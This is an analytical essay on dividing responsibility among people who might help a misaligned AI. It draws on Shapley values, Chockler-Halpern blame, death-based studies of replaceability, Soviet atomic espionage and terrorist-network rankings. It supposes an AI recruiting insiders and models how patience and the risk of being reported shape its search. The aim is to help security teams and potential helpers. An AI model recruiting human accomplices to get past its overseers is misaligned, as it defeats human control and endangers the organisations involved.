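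The set needs some limit on its members, because the victim would also have lived if both gunmen and Fred Astaire had all acted differently, and Parfit doesn't want to blame Fred Astaire. He therefore picks the smallest group whose members could have prevented the harm by all acting differently. With a misaligned AI, that group is the AI alone, since nothing would have happened without it, and the test excludes interchangeable helpers just as it excludes Fred Astaire. We can apply the test to the helpers only if we treat the AI as part of the situation rather than as a member of the group.

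Philosophers dispute whether an act can be wrong because it is part of a set of acts that together cause harm. Ben Eggleston argued that this idea gives moral weight to merely taking part, which would conflict with rejecting the share-of-the-total view. Petersson (2004), in *The Second Mistake in Moral Mathematics*, replies that an act can be wrong in this way even if participation doesn't matter for its own sake.

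Parfit (1988) withdrew the claim in *What We Together Do*, an unfinished draft. He now thought the likely effects of single acts were enough. If the gunmen agreed beforehand to shoot, each made the other's shot more likely by agreeing. If they hadn't agreed, but there was even a slight chance that the other would hold back, holding back could not have made things worse and might have saved a life. This explanation fails only when each is certain that the other will shoot, and Parfit then looks at their motives. Real holders are almost never that certain, so most of the help that was wrong on his earlier view is also wrong on his later one, and the ordinary formula (1 − r)(p1 − p0) is enough to show this.

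The draft also warns against reading Shapley values as amounts of blame. Parfit denies that blame is a fixed quantity to share out. Two murderers who together kill one person don't each deserve half the blame that a single murderer would.

### Degrees of responsibility and blame

Saying that a group did harm doesn't settle how responsible each member is. In *Parfit and Moral Mathematics*, Shrader-Frechette (1987) objected that Parfit assumed there was an easy way to infer responsibility for one act from the effects of a set of acts. Computer scientists have since proposed several ways to do this.

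Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, start from the fact that a person who made no difference might have made one if a few other people had acted differently. They define a person's degree of responsibility for an outcome as

**1/(1 + m)**

where m is the smallest number of other changes that would have made this person's act decisive. If a candidate wins an election 6–5, every supporter's vote is decisive, so m is 0 and each supporter has a responsibility of 1. If the candidate wins 11–0, five other people would have to switch before one more switch could change the result, so each voter's responsibility is 1/6. Someone who did not cause the outcome at all has a responsibility of 0.

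In the game with one insider and ten helpers, the insider is already decisive when everyone helps, while a helper would become decisive if the other nine refused.

| Measure | Insider | Each helper |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual contribution | 1 | 0 |
| Shapley value | 0.492 | 0.0015 |
| Degree of responsibility | 1 | 0.1 |

A tenth seems closer to ordinary judgements about the helpers than zero or 0.0015. But degrees of responsibility don't add up to a fixed total, and some important changes barely affect them. If all twenty administrators help, each has a responsibility of 1/20 when the AI needs only one of them and 1/19 when it needs two, although each administrator's Shapley value doubles.

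Responsibility in this sense depends on what actually happened, which a person deciding beforehand doesn't know. Chockler and Halpern therefore define a degree of blame as the responsibility a person should expect to have, given their beliefs before acting. In their example, ten marksmen fire at a prisoner, knowing that only one has live bullets but not which one. That marksman has a responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but each has a degree of blame of 1/10. Chockler and Halpern note that courts may ask what a person should have believed, so a careless doctor can't escape blame through ignorance. Their definition leaves out intentions, which ordinary moral judgements include.

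Degree of blame assigns more to replaceable people than the counterfactual measure does. Suppose one of twenty administrators agrees to help, each of the others independently has a one in ten chance of helping, and the AI needs help from just one of them to succeed. The administrator's counterfactual contribution is 0.14, the chance that nobody else helps. Their degree of blame is 0.44, because it also includes a share of the responsibility in cases where others help.

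### Groups that could have coordinated

*Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings* (Friedenberg and Halpern, 2019) considers a hundred fishermen whose lake will lose all its fish if at least ten of them overfish. Each correctly expects ten others to overfish, and so overfishes too. Each fisherman alone has almost no effect on the outcome. As a group, they could have saved the fish, and how much blame they deserve depends on how hard it would have been to coordinate. They deserve little blame if they had no common language, but a lot if they could easily have agreed on fines.

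The formula multiplies the reduction in harm the group could have achieved by a factor that falls from 1 towards 0 as coordinating gets harder. It then uses the Shapley value to divide the group's blame among its members. For A and B, the two holders whose joint refusal would lower the AI's chance of success by 30 points, a factor of 0.9 gives the pair 27 points of blame, or 13.5 each. If they had no practical way to coordinate and the factor was 0.1, each would get 1.5.

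People who do the right thing quietly can still get some blame. In one example, a seven-member committee fails to pass a good bill. A member who votes for it has a blameworthiness of 0.022, compared with 0.073 for a member with the same beliefs and costs who votes against it. The supporter could have pressured the others but didn't, much like a holder who refuses an AI's offer but warns nobody.

Friedenberg and Halpern discuss two reasons to doubt that blame can always be divided among individuals. The philosopher D. E. Cooper compared group responsibility to a stew whose flavour comes from how the ingredients combine, so that no ingredient supplies a particular fraction of it. The law also sometimes makes each of several wrongdoers liable for the full damage, although this may only be to ensure that the victim gets paid.

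*Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (Mu and Najib, May 2026) presents a model that is stricter on people who could have prevented the harm. In its example, two self-driving cars approach an icy junction. The first car's brakes would fail to stop it 20% of the time, and the second's 60% of the time. Neither car brakes, and they crash. The model values each coalition by assuming that everyone outside it does their best to prevent the crash. The chance of a crash is then 1 if neither brakes, 0.6 if only the second brakes, 0.2 if only the first does, and 0.12 if both do. Averaging over the two orders in which the cars can join the coalition gives the first car 0.64 of the responsibility and the second 0.24. The first gets more because its brakes were better, so it could have done more to avoid the crash. The remaining 0.12 goes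 to neither car, because it is the chance that they would have crashed even if both had braked.

For holders, this assumption changes the baseline from refusing quietly to refusing and raising the alarm. In the first section's example, that raises one person's contribution from 6 points to 28. A security officer who helps the AI would therefore get more of the blame than a colleague who gives the same help but whose warning nobody would have listened to.

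### Which roles to protect

A security team has to decide before it knows who will do what. *A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation* (Baier, Funke and Majumdar, 2021) distinguishes forward responsibility, which is assigned before anyone acts, from responsibility assigned after an event. A group has forward responsibility for an outcome if its members can together guarantee that the outcome won't happen and no smaller part of the group can. Among the people in the game with one insider and ten helpers, the insider alone is such a group, and so are all ten helpers together.

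A team with limited money also needs to know how much each safeguard would reduce the AI's chance of success. Suppose, as before, that the insider has a 1% chance of helping the AI, each of the ten helpers has a 10% chance, and the AI is certain to try. The AI's chance of success is then 0.65%. If better pay or supervision halves the insider's chance of helping, the AI's chance falls to 0.33%. Halving one helper's chance lowers it only to 0.63%, and halving the chance for all ten lowers it to 0.40%.

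Protecting the insider therefore achieves about 17 times as much as protecting one helper, even though the insider's Shapley value is 325 times the helper's. Birnbaum's measure is better for this decision when the team can estimate each person's probability of helping. Otherwise, the Shapley value gives a rough ranking. In either case, the team should compare the benefit with the cost, since ten helpers may be cheaper to supervise than one chief executive.

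### People whose choices are correlated

Most of these calculations assume that people choose independently. The formula (1 − r)(p1 − p0) still works when they don't, as long as r is the chance that someone would replace this person if they refused, but people disagree about what should go into the formula.

If colleagues would follow a person's example, their reactions are effects of that person's choice and belong in the estimate. The dispute concerns people like A and B, whose choices may be alike even though neither influences the other. Suppose the twenty administrators share a workplace culture in which either 2% or 18% of people would help the AI, and the two rates are equally likely. The average is 10%, as before. With independent choices and a gap of 0.30, one administrator's help was worth 4.1 points.

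An administrator who feels inclined to help has evidence that the others are willing too, because such people are nine times as common in the more willing culture. The chance that nobody else steps in falls to 9%, and the administrator's contribution falls to 2.7 points. But if the administrator counts their own refusal as evidence of the less willing culture, the chance that nobody else steps in rises to 38%, and the estimated difference between helping and refusing rises to 11.4 points.

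Causal decision theory, which counts only what an act brings about, supports the smaller figure, because one administrator's refusal doesn't change the culture. Evidential decision theory, which also counts what an act indicates about other people, supports the larger one. Philosophers haven't settled which theory is right, so an estimate for people this similar should give both figures.

### A rule for choosing

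Someone deciding whether to help should use their counterfactual contribution, measured against quiet refusal and using honest probabilities for what others will do. A Shapley value should not replace it, however small or large the share looks. The main exception is people who can still agree on a joint plan, who should compare everyone helping with everyone refusing. Parfit holds that a person who has made the best choice open to one individual should also ask whether a group they belong to could do better, and persuade the group if possible.

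Someone dividing blame afterwards can use the Shapley value if the shares must add up to a total, as when a court divides damages. They should leave out the AI and anyone whose choice was never in question, and state who is included. If the shares don't have to add up to a total, the degree of responsibility is easier to explain and less sensitive to who is included. Neither measure accounts for motives, so neither can settle what punishment a person deserves.

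For deciding which roles to protect, the default is Birnbaum's measure, or the Shapley value when nobody can estimate who is willing to help the AI. Correlation between people's choices matters here too, whichever decision theory one accepts, because a security team can often change many people's choices at once. If the twenty administrators might all accept for the same reason, such as a pay cut, the team should estimate the effect of removing that reason for all twenty together, because adding up their separate contributions would give the wrong answer.

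## How hard people are to replace: evidence from sudden deaths

A person who wants to know what their refusal would change needs to estimate r, the chance that someone else fills the role. This is the hardest input to observe. An organisation can count its administrators, and a panel can judge how far an AI would get if a role were empty, but r depends on how other people would respond to an offer that most of them have never received. People who have quietly refused such an offer leave no record.

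To measure how hard people are to replace, economists study those who died unexpectedly while still in their jobs. The timing of an accident or a stroke has little to do with how the employer was doing, so comparing organisations that lost someone with similar ones that didn't shows the effect of the loss itself. Ordinary departures are a poorer guide because they rarely happen by chance. People leave failing firms, so if a company does badly after its chief engineer resigns, the engineer may have seen trouble coming. Employers also lay off the staff they can most easily spare, and someone who plans to retire can train a successor.

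### Workers in small German firms

In *How Substitutable Are Workers?*, Jäger and Heining (2022) used German social security records to study the deaths of 33,786 workers at firms with 3 to 30 full-time employees. They left out workers aged 65 or over and anyone who had been in hospital or on long sick leave in the previous five years, since an employer might have prepared for those deaths. They matched each worker who died with one of the same age, sex and education, with similar pay, at a firm of the same size where nobody died that year. Pay in the two groups had followed the same trend before the deaths.

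The firms that lost someone hired an average of 0.40 extra people in the first year, 0.22 in the second and 0.08 in the third. These figures add up to less than one partly because some of the workers who died would soon have left anyway. At the yearly staff count, about six months after the average death, the firms were 0.34 workers short. They would have been about 0.87 short if they had done nothing, so they had made up roughly 61% of the loss. A year later the shortfall was too small to distinguish from zero.

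Firms can fill a dead worker's position more easily than they can replace the work that person did. In the year after a death, coworkers' pay rose by an average of €173, or 0.6%, and coworkers became slightly more likely to stay. If the firm could have hired an equally good person at the going rate, the death would not have changed what it was willing to pay everyone else. Jäger and Heining conclude that firms were paying to keep people they could not easily replace. If coworkers had instead demanded more money because the workplace had become sad or frightening, more of them should have left.

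In their main model, which is based on these responses, replacing one more worker costs 2.3 to 3 years' pay, while surveys of employers usually find about a month's pay. The figure depends heavily on the model. A simpler calculation, which divides the extra pay by the extra time that coworkers stayed, gives about one year's pay, still around twelve times the survey figure.

Specialised people were harder to replace. Jäger and Heining classed an occupation as specialised if its pay rises steeply with experience. When someone in a highly specialised occupation died, coworkers in the same broad line of work earned €322 more the next year, while those in other lines earned €364 less. Colleagues who could partly stand in for the dead person became more valuable. The others had probably depended on work that nobody was now doing as well as that person had.

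Workers were also harder to replace in thin local labour markets, where few people nearby did the same job. In specialised occupations, colleagues in the same line of work got an average raise of €440 in thin markets and €111 in thick ones, while firms made 0.36 extra hires in thin markets and 0.48 in thick ones. Across all occupations, replacement costs in the model were about twice as high in thin markets.

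High unemployment did not make people easier to replace. Raises were, if anything, larger where unemployment was higher, perhaps because a firm with more applicants has to spend more effort finding a good one. A long list of people who might do a job is therefore weaker evidence of a high r than it looks.

### Founders of Norwegian startups

The average German worker who died had been at the firm for nine and a half years, but the firm's existence didn't depend on that worker, whereas a startup's may depend on its founder. *Entrepreneur Death and Startup Performance* (Becker and Hvide, 2022) studied nearly 1,500 entrepreneurs who died. According to Monash Business School's *Can a company survive the sudden death of an entrepreneur?*, the study used tax records for 73,000 Norwegian firms founded between 1999 and 2015, and counted as an entrepreneur anyone who owned at least 10% of a firm at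 the start.

One study compared startups that lost an entrepreneur to death with startups that did not. Small startups often closed after the death. Larger ones were more likely to survive, but the death cut their sales by about 60% on average.

Some of that damage could come from the disruption of replacing any leader. Becker and Hvide checked this by comparing firms whose chief executive had died. The harm was much greater when the chief executive had founded the firm than when they had been hired from outside. It was also smaller when the founder who died had supplied money but hadn't worked in the business.

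An earlier draft, *Do Entrepreneurs Matter?* (Becker and Hvide, 2015), used a different sample of 205 founders who had each held a majority stake in their firm. It found no sign that the firms had recovered even four or five years after the founder's death. The firms also became twice as likely to go bankrupt, which suggests that the effect isn't due only to heirs choosing to close the business.

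Founders probably become easier to replace as their firms mature, although the evidence is mixed. The draft found weaker effects in firms more than seven years old, but the published study still found a serious loss of sales in firms older than eight. The draft also cites a 1985 study of 53 listed American companies, in which share prices rose when a founder who was chief executive died, apparently because investors expected the company to do better under someone else.

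Choi, Goldschlag and colleagues (2021), in *Founding Teams and Startup Performance*, found that ordinary early employees matter to a young firm as well as founders, so they may also be hard to replace. The first person to do a job with a common title can therefore have knowledge that no one else has.

Death studies measure the combined effect of how often a replacement appears and how good the replacement is, so a 60% fall in sales doesn't translate directly into a value of r. Suppose sales would drop to zero if nobody took over from the founder. A 60% fall could then mean that the firm had a 40% chance of finding a perfect replacement, or that it was certain to find a replacement who could keep only 40% of the sales.

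One way to deal with this is to weight replacements by quality, so that someone half as good counts as half a replacement. The founder's r is then 0.4 in both cases, or lower if sales would not have dropped to zero.

### National leaders

A national leader who dies is usually replaced quickly, so the effect of the death mainly reflects how much the successor differs. Jones and Olken (2005), in *Do Leaders Matter?*, studied 57 leaders who died in office of natural causes or in accidents between 1945 and 2000. They excluded assassinations because a country's troubles might have provoked them. For each leader, they compared average economic growth in the five years before the death with growth in the five years after it, leaving out the year of the death. They then tested whether the change was unusually large for that country.

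Economic growth changed more around these deaths than it normally did. Jones and Olken calculate that a leader one standard deviation better than average, or better than about five leaders in six, adds around 1.5 percentage points to annual growth. Over ten years, that makes the economy about 16% larger than it would be under an average leader. For autocrats the figure was 2.1 points, and the effect was strongest for those who ruled without political parties or a legislature. Leaders' deaths in democracies had no detectable effect on growth.

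Mozambique's economy shrank by 7.7% a year under Samora Machel and grew by 2.4% a year after his death. Other countries did worse after losing a leader. Growth under many successors differed from growth under their predecessors, but the average change across all 57 deaths was almost exactly zero.

This makes the result for democracies ambiguous. If successive leaders resemble each other, Jones and Olken's test detects no effect even when the office is powerful. A prime minister's contribution may be small because a party colleague would do the same things (a high r), or because parliament and the courts limit what any prime minister can do (a small gap between p1 and p0).

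Critics have questioned the growth figures that Jones and Olken used, which came from the Penn World Table, a standard set of international income data. *Is Newer Better?* (Johnson, Larson and colleagues, 2009) compared two versions of the table released four years apart. Equatorial Guinea was the slowest-growing of 40 African countries in the older version and the second fastest in the newer one, for much the same period. Figures for single years changed far more between versions than long averages did, and results that depend on single-year figures were less reliable.

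*Shrinking dictators* (Easterly and Pennings, 2017) reports that the contrast between autocrats and democrats reversed when Johnson and colleagues repeated the analysis with the newer data. In that analysis, democratic leaders affected growth and autocrats did not. The original sample contained only 22 democratic leaders, so it could easily have missed an effect among them.

In *Leader Value Added*, Easterly and Pennings (2020) tried to identify which individual leaders had affected economic growth, using a method for judging teachers, whose pupils' test scores reflect luck as well as teaching. Average growth under a leader was so noisy that the best estimate of the leader's own contribution was, on average, only about a sixth as far from the norm as the growth rate itself. Only about 45 of the 650 leaders who had served at least three years had a contribution statistically distinguishable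 from zero.

Autocrats were not over-represented among the 45. Easterly and Pennings found that the quality of leaders varied more in autocracies, but growth there was also more erratic, which made individual leaders' effects harder to detect. The published version, *Leader value added* (2025), more cautiously describes autocrats as "not much more likely" than democrats to stand out.

These results show that a few years of economic growth aren't enough to tell whether a particular leader made a difference, so the other 605 leaders may still have mattered. Crediting an autocrat for a boom or blaming one for a slump is usually a guess.

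A different test supports part of Jones and Olken's original conclusion. In *Leadership or luck?*, Berry and Fowler (2021) repeatedly shuffled the order in which each country's leaders had served and found that the real order explained growth better than the shuffled ones, especially in autocracies. Using the same method, they found that governors affected crime and public budgets but not overall prosperity, and they found little evidence that chief executives affected their firms' performance. That last result is easier to reconcile with the Norwegian one if most of those chief executives were running mature companies that they hadn't founded.

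National leaders, as a group, do seem to affect growth. Autocrats plausibly matter more, since two methods support that claim, but the result is too sensitive to the data to count as settled. There is no good basis for calling any particular ruler irreplaceable. The same caution applies to a chief executive or minister whom an AI might approach, because success during someone's tenure is weak evidence that the person caused it.

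### From a death to a refusal

When someone dies, their organisation already relies on them, whereas a person can refuse to help an AI before the role is filled, when the AI has not yet built anything around them and can still ask someone else or change its plan. This difference raises r, but by less if the helper backs out halfway through, which is closer to what happened to the German and Norwegian firms.

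A death also differs from a refusal in that it creates a vacancy, which the employer tries to fill. A manager who quietly refuses to help the AI usually keeps the job, so the company has no reason to appoint someone else. The AI then has to find another person who already holds the same authority, or wait for the manager to leave. This lowers r, especially when only one person holds the post.

Secrecy makes people even harder for a misaligned AI to replace. German firms struggled to replace specialists in thin markets, even though they could advertise, offer a normal wage and expect most qualified people to consider the job. An AI's market is thinner still because few qualified people would be willing to work with it, so if fifty people have a skill, there may be one candidate or none.

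On the other hand, an AI may be patient and try many people. The German firms closed most of their staffing gap within about a year and a half, so an AI that can wait for years should find replacements that an AI in a hurry would miss. It can also sift candidates more easily than a small firm can, which weakens the lesson from areas with high unemployment.

How far patience raises r depends on the risk that someone reports the offer. Suppose the AI asks one person at a time. Each agrees with probability w, reports the offer with probability q, or quietly refuses. If a report ends the search and there are m other people to ask, the chance that the AI finds a replacement is

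**r = [w/(w + q)] × [1 − (1 − w − q)^m]**

However many people the AI asks, r is at most w/(w + q), which is one half if people are as likely to report the offer as to accept it.

The earlier r of 0.86 for the twenty administrators assumed that one in ten was willing and that the AI could ask the other nineteen at no risk. If one in ten would also report the offer, r falls to 0.49. With a gap of 0.30, one administrator's contribution rises from about 4 percentage points to 15. If only one in fifty would report it, r is 0.76 and the contribution is about 7 points.

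An AI might survive being reported, in which case these figures are too low. Even so, the calculation shows why patience helps most with jobs that look harmless. Few people would report a request to collect a parcel, so the AI can keep asking until someone says yes. But each person it asks to misuse a senior position could report it and end the whole effort.

A startup suffers when its founder dies partly because the plan and much of the know-how were in the founder's head. A misaligned AI would normally hold the plan itself and could explain it to the next helper. That makes a helper easier to replace than a founder, except where the helper supplies something the AI can't pass on, such as colleagues' trust or a practised skill.

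### Ranges for the replacement probability

No study has measured r for people helping a misaligned AI, so the figures below are judgements based on the death studies and adjusted for these differences. They apply when the AI has at least a year. They already count a weaker replacement as a partial replacement, so an estimate that uses them should leave out d, the separate term for a worse substitute. The last column gives one person's contribution when the gap between p1 and p0 is 0.30.

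| Role | Plausible range for r | Middle value | One person's contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common role, such as a routine task that looks harmless | 0.90 to 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.3 to 3 points |
| Specialised role, such as a system administrator or a skilled technician | 0.2 to 0.8 | 0.5 | 6 to 24 points |
| Top position, such as the only person who can approve a decision | 0 to 0.5 | 0.2 | 15 to 30 points |

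For the common role, the German firms made up most of their losses within about six months and nearly all a year later. An AI can do better than these firms because it may need someone only for a single task, not a permanent job. The bottom of the range allows for small towns with few candidates and for early helpers who have learned things a newcomer would not know.

The range for the specialised role is wide because nobody knows how willing people are. For the twenty administrators alone, r runs from 0.17 to 0.76, depending on guesses about how many are willing and how many would report the offer. Someone who can count the people who hold a role and make an informed guess about their willingness should calculate r directly instead of using the table.

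The range for the top position starts at zero because a sole holder who refuses to help may stay in the post for years. The upper limit is slightly above the 0.4 that the Norwegian startups suggest, since the AI can explain its plan to a successor. National leaders' successors were on average just as good for growth, but this doesn't justify a higher limit, because a leader can run an economy without being willing to betray anyone. If one in ten potential successors would help the AI, it has only a one in ten chance of getting help from the new leader, even if a change of leader is certain.

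Shorter deadlines lower all three ranges. Even an employer hiring openly for ordinary work had made up only about 61% of the loss after six months. If an AI needs help within days, there may be no time to find or train anyone, in which case r is close to the chance that a suitable person has already agreed.

The gap of 0.30 is too large for some top positions, such as that of a chief executive who needs the board's approval for every important decision. With a gap of 0.05 and an r of 0.2, that executive contributes 4 points, while a technician with a gap of 0.30 and an r of 0.5 contributes 15.

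## Estimates made for spies and covert groups

A person who helps a misaligned AI would be working in secret for something that colleagues would try to stop. That would make the person more like a spy or a member of a covert group than like the workers and founders in the death studies, who helped their firms openly. Historians have estimated how many months sooner the Soviet Union built an atomic bomb because of its spies, and mathematicians have ranked the members of terrorist networks by Shapley value.

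### What Fuchs and Hall supplied

The Soviet bomb is the best-documented case of insiders helping an outside power. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist and communist, worked on Britain's nuclear project and then on the American one, the Manhattan Project. In 1944 he moved to Los Alamos, the laboratory in New Mexico that designed the bombs. He gave the Soviets data about plutonium, which their scientists had no samples of, and in June 1945 he gave them a detailed description of the plutonium bomb. The first Soviet bomb, tested on 29 August 1949, copied that design, as the historian David Holloway explained in the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *David Holloway’s Interview* (2018).

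Theodore Hall, a 19-year-old physicist at Los Alamos, volunteered his help to the Soviets in the autumn of 1944. Like Fuchs, he worked on the plutonium bomb, but in a more junior post. Smithsonian Magazine's *Spies Who Spilled Atomic Bomb Secrets* credits him with sending vital secrets before Fuchs did. That head start probably mattered little, because the Soviet project was still small in May 1945. Stalin turned it into a crash programme only after Hiroshima, when both men's information was already available.

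The two men's arrival also shows how quickly a replacement probability can change. The historian John Earl Haynes says in *John Earl Haynes's Interview* (National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, 2017) that the intelligence agency later called the KGB got almost nothing from American scientists between 1941 and 1943, despite repeated approaches. In 1944 it gained three sources on the plutonium bomb: Fuchs, Hall and a machinist, David Greenglass. Someone estimating r in 1943 would have put it near zero, but a year later it was close to one for much of the same information.

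### How much time the spies saved

In *Catching Fuchs*, a book review for History Today, Rodric Braithwaite, a former British ambassador to Moscow, cites an estimate that Fuchs brought the Soviet bomb forward by six months to two years. Georgi Flerov, a physicist who worked on the bomb, told an interviewer in 1989 that information from spies had saved one or two years at most. A few months later he said eighteen months or two years, according to the interviewer's account in Salon. The Federation of American Scientists (1994) mentioned estimates that all the spies together saved about two years.

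These figures agree fairly well, but none of them is a measurement. Flerov admitted that he had never seen any of the intelligence. He also felt that the secret police were taking credit that belonged to the scientists. That gave him a reason to choose a low number, so his estimate of two years is harder to dismiss as an exaggeration.

Historians who think the spies saved a lot of time argue that they spared Soviet physicists from trying methods that didn't work. Haynes argues that these physicists already understood the theory, but the Americans had tried many ways of putting it into practice, and the spies revealed which ones worked. His conclusion that the Soviet Union built its bomb in a fraction of the time the Americans took is an overstatement, because the Soviet crash programme lasted about four years, roughly as long as the Manhattan Project, as The New York Review of Books noted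 in a 1995 review of Holloway's history. A poorer country that had just lost 26 or 27 million people would probably have taken longer without help, but the comparison doesn't show how much longer.

The case for a smaller saving is that a bomb design is useless without material to put in it. In the comments on *Why spy?*, a post on his nuclear history blog, Wellerstein (2015) points out that producing that material is most of the work, and that the Soviet Union had to figure out most of it alone. In August 1945 its leaders did not know where they would get enough uranium. By 1951 more than 600,000 people were involved in the project, about half of them mining or looking for uranium. Engineers had to shut down the first plutonium reactor for a year. Soviet scientists also spent time checking Fuchs's description because they couldn't be sure it was reliable.

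Saving time on one part of a project makes the whole project finish sooner only if that part was delaying the rest. Suppose producing plutonium for a bomb takes 48 months with or without spies, while designing the bomb takes 36 months with their help and 60 without it. The spies save 24 months of design work, but the bomb is finished only 12 months sooner. If the plutonium took 60 months, the bomb would be finished no sooner. Someone who gives an AI a finished plan for a task may likewise contribute little if the AI still has to wait a year for equipment.

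A lucky find may have saved the Soviet project as much time as espionage did. Soviet scientists searching Germany in 1945 found about 100 tons of uranium oxide. According to Holloway, Igor Kurchatov, the project's scientific head, estimated that this saved a year in building the first experimental reactor.

Another way to estimate the spies' effect is to compare the date of the Soviet test with forecasts by people who didn't know about the spies. In 1946 American intelligence analysts expected a Soviet bomb between 1950 and 1953, so the test came between four months and more than four years earlier than they expected. But Kurchatov, who had the spies' information, had promised that a bomb would be ready in 1947, and it was two years late. Forecasting errors were as large as the effect historians are trying to measure. Wellerstein thinks it is quite difficult to quantify the time saved, partly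 because Soviet scientists redid all the work independently.

Fuchs's help with the hydrogen bomb may have been worth nothing. In 1948 he passed on American ideas from a 1946 conference. Hans Bethe, who had led the theoretical division at Los Alamos, wrote in 1952 that every important point of the 1946 programme had turned out to be wrong. He thought the Soviet Union would have wasted a lot of effort if it had relied on it (Hirsch and Mathews, 1990, *The H-Bomb*). The Soviet government set up two groups to study the problem and gave the intelligence to only one. Andrei Sakharov, in the other group, came up with the design that the Soviet Union tested in 1953. This comparison is weak because the groups contained different people, but it fits Bethe's view. Even an honest, accurate report of what an organisation believes can set the recipient back if those beliefs are wrong.

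People who agree on how many months the spies saved can also disagree about how much that mattered. Braithwaite finds six months to two years insignificant beside a nuclear confrontation that lasted decades. Haynes thinks the timing made the Cold War more dangerous, because Stalin gave the bomb as one of three reasons for letting North Korea invade the South in 1950. An 18-month delay would have moved the first test from August 1949 to February 1951, eight months after the invasion began. Stalin would still have had the bomb before he died in March 1953.

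### Dividing 18 months between two spies

Suppose that Fuchs and Hall together saved the Soviet programme 18 months. The participants are the two spies and the programme, and a coalition's value is the number of months it saves. A coalition saves nothing unless it includes the programme and at least one spy.

If both men supplied the same information, either one alone would have saved the full 18 months, so each man's counterfactual contribution is zero. The case has the same structure as the earlier game with one AI and two interchangeable helpers, so each spy's Shapley value is a sixth of the total, or 3 months, and the programme's is 12 months. If each man supplied a different half of the information, his counterfactual contribution is 9 months and his Shapley value is 4.5 months, which leaves 9 months for the programme.

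The record is nearer to the first case. Both men worked at the same laboratory on the same bomb, and Haynes thinks the great advantage of several sources was that the KGB could check them against each other. But the overlap was not complete. Fuchs was the senior scientist and probably knew more. In an invented middle case, Fuchs alone would have saved 17 months and Hall alone 10. Fuchs's counterfactual contribution is then 18 − 10 = 8 months, and Hall's is 18 − 17 = 1.

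| What the two men supplied | Counterfactual contribution (Fuchs, Hall) | Shapley value (Fuchs, Hall, programme) | Shapley value with the programme taken as given (Fuchs, Hall) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same information | 0, 0 | 3, 3, 12 | 9, 9 |
| Separate halves | 9, 9 | 4.5, 4.5, 9 | 9, 9 |
| Mostly the same, with more from Fuchs | 8, 1 | 5.5, 2, 10.5 | 12.5, 5.5 |

The last column takes the Soviet programme as given, which is sensible for comparing the spies. It gives each man nine months whether they duplicated each other's work completely or not at all. A reader can't tell from those shares alone whether stopping one spy would have delayed the bomb by nine months or had no effect.

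The published estimates have the same ambiguity. Historians seldom say whether "Fuchs saved a year" means compared with having no spies or compared with having Hall and Greenglass but not Fuchs. The first comparison could give 17 months and the second 8, as in the middle case.

Hall had to choose without knowing what anyone else would supply. If he had thought there was an even chance that someone else would pass on the same information, his expected contribution would have been 9 months.

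Information is unusually easy to duplicate, so people who could tell an AI the same fact are more likely to make one another redundant than people who would have to keep working for it. A second copy of a design only confirms the first, while a second technician may be useful every time a machine breaks. The value of confirmation also depends on how well the recipient can check a claim. A British report showing that an atomic bomb was feasible reached Moscow in October 1941, but nobody acted on it at first, partly because the head of the secret police suspected a trap. An AI that could test such a report itself would need a second source less.

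### Ranking the members of a covert group

A historian can consider every coalition of two spies separately, but a terrorist network may have dozens of members, so mathematicians use a formula to value its coalitions. *Cooperative game theoretic centrality analysis of terrorist networks* (Lindelauf, Hamers and Husslage, 2013) ranked members of Jemaah Islamiyah, which bombed Bali in 2002, and of the al-Qaeda group behind the attacks of 11 September 2001. The ranking was meant to help security agencies decide whom to watch. The method combines the links between members with individual attributes such as money or technical skill. According to Univers' *Math helps to find terrorists*, the personal data included attendance at meetings and training camps and signs of radicalisation.

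For the Bali network, a coalition was worth nothing unless its members could all reach one another through links within it. Otherwise its value was

**number of links / total weight of those links**

as Michalak, Rahwan and colleagues explain in *Computational Analysis of Connectivity Games*. A link's weight can represent how often two people communicate, in which case a group that stays connected with little communication scores higher.

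Husslage, Borm and colleagues (2014), in *Ranking Terrorists in Networks*, revised the method for the 19 hijackers of 11 September. In their version, a connected coalition of at least two people is worth

**(sum of the members' weights) × (weight of the strongest link)**

and a disconnected coalition is worth as much as its most valuable connected part. Analysts set each person's weight between 1 and 4, using information from the official inquiry into the attacks.

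Consider a planner and a financier who know each other only through a go-between. The financier has a weight of 4, and the other two people and both links each have a weight of 1. The planner and the go-between are worth 2 together, the go-between and the financier 5, and all three 6. The planner and the financier are worth nothing without the go-between. Averaging what each person adds over the six orders in which they could join gives the go-between 3.17, the financier 2.17 and the planner 0.67.

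Standard network measures use only the pattern of links. They count a person's contacts (degree), measure how short the paths to everyone else are (closeness), or count how often the person lies on the shortest path between two others (betweenness). All three would rank the go-between first and the other two equally. The Shapley ranking separates those two because it also counts what each person brings.

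In the Bali case, the group's bomb expert ranked low on the standard measures but in the top five by Shapley value, where one of the suicide bombers ranked third. Michalak and colleagues report this as evidence for the new method. The result is encouraging, but investigators already knew what both men had done, and a researcher choosing among several ways to value a coalition can easily end up preferring one that ranks the right people highest.

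These formulas would also overrate go-betweens in a group that an AI had assembled. If the AI can talk to each helper directly, nobody needs the go-between's introductions. If the AI is taken as given and each person adds only their own weight, the shares in the example become 4 for the financier and 1 for each of the others, which moves the go-between from first place to a tie for last.

### How stable the rankings are

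Husslage and colleagues tested their ranking by slightly changing the data and checking whether the top five hijackers changed. In 1,000 simulations, they randomly added or removed up to four links in the 33-link network. The top five stayed the same in half of the simulations, and only one person dropped out in another quarter. In a second set of 1,000 simulations, they gave random weights to four randomly chosen hijackers. Only one of the top five changed in almost three quarters of those cases.

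The ranking was more sensitive to the strength of a single link. Husslage and colleagues raised the weight of each link in turn from 1 to 4. In half the cases, at most one person left the top five, but the other results varied more. One change moved the two lowest-ranked hijackers into the top five and altered the ranking more than a random reshuffle would on average. This sensitivity arises because the formula multiplies the whole coalition's weight by its strongest link, so one pair who talk often can quadruple the value of every connected group that includes them both.

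Husslage and colleagues conclude that the method is robust to small changes in the data. That conclusion is fair for missing links, but the result for link weights shows that one judgement by an analyst can decide who looks important. A ranking based on the wrong formula could also pass the same test, so passing it doesn't show that a ranking is accurate.

van Campen, Hamers and colleagues (2016), in *A New Approximation Method for the Shapley Value*, extended the analysis to 69 people, including accomplices. They estimated the values by sampling orders, with an adjustment that made everyone appear equally often in every position. In tests on artificial games, this cut the average error by almost 30% compared with ordinary random sampling. For the real network, 10,000 orders took five minutes, and increasing the number to 500,000 did not change who was in the top ten.

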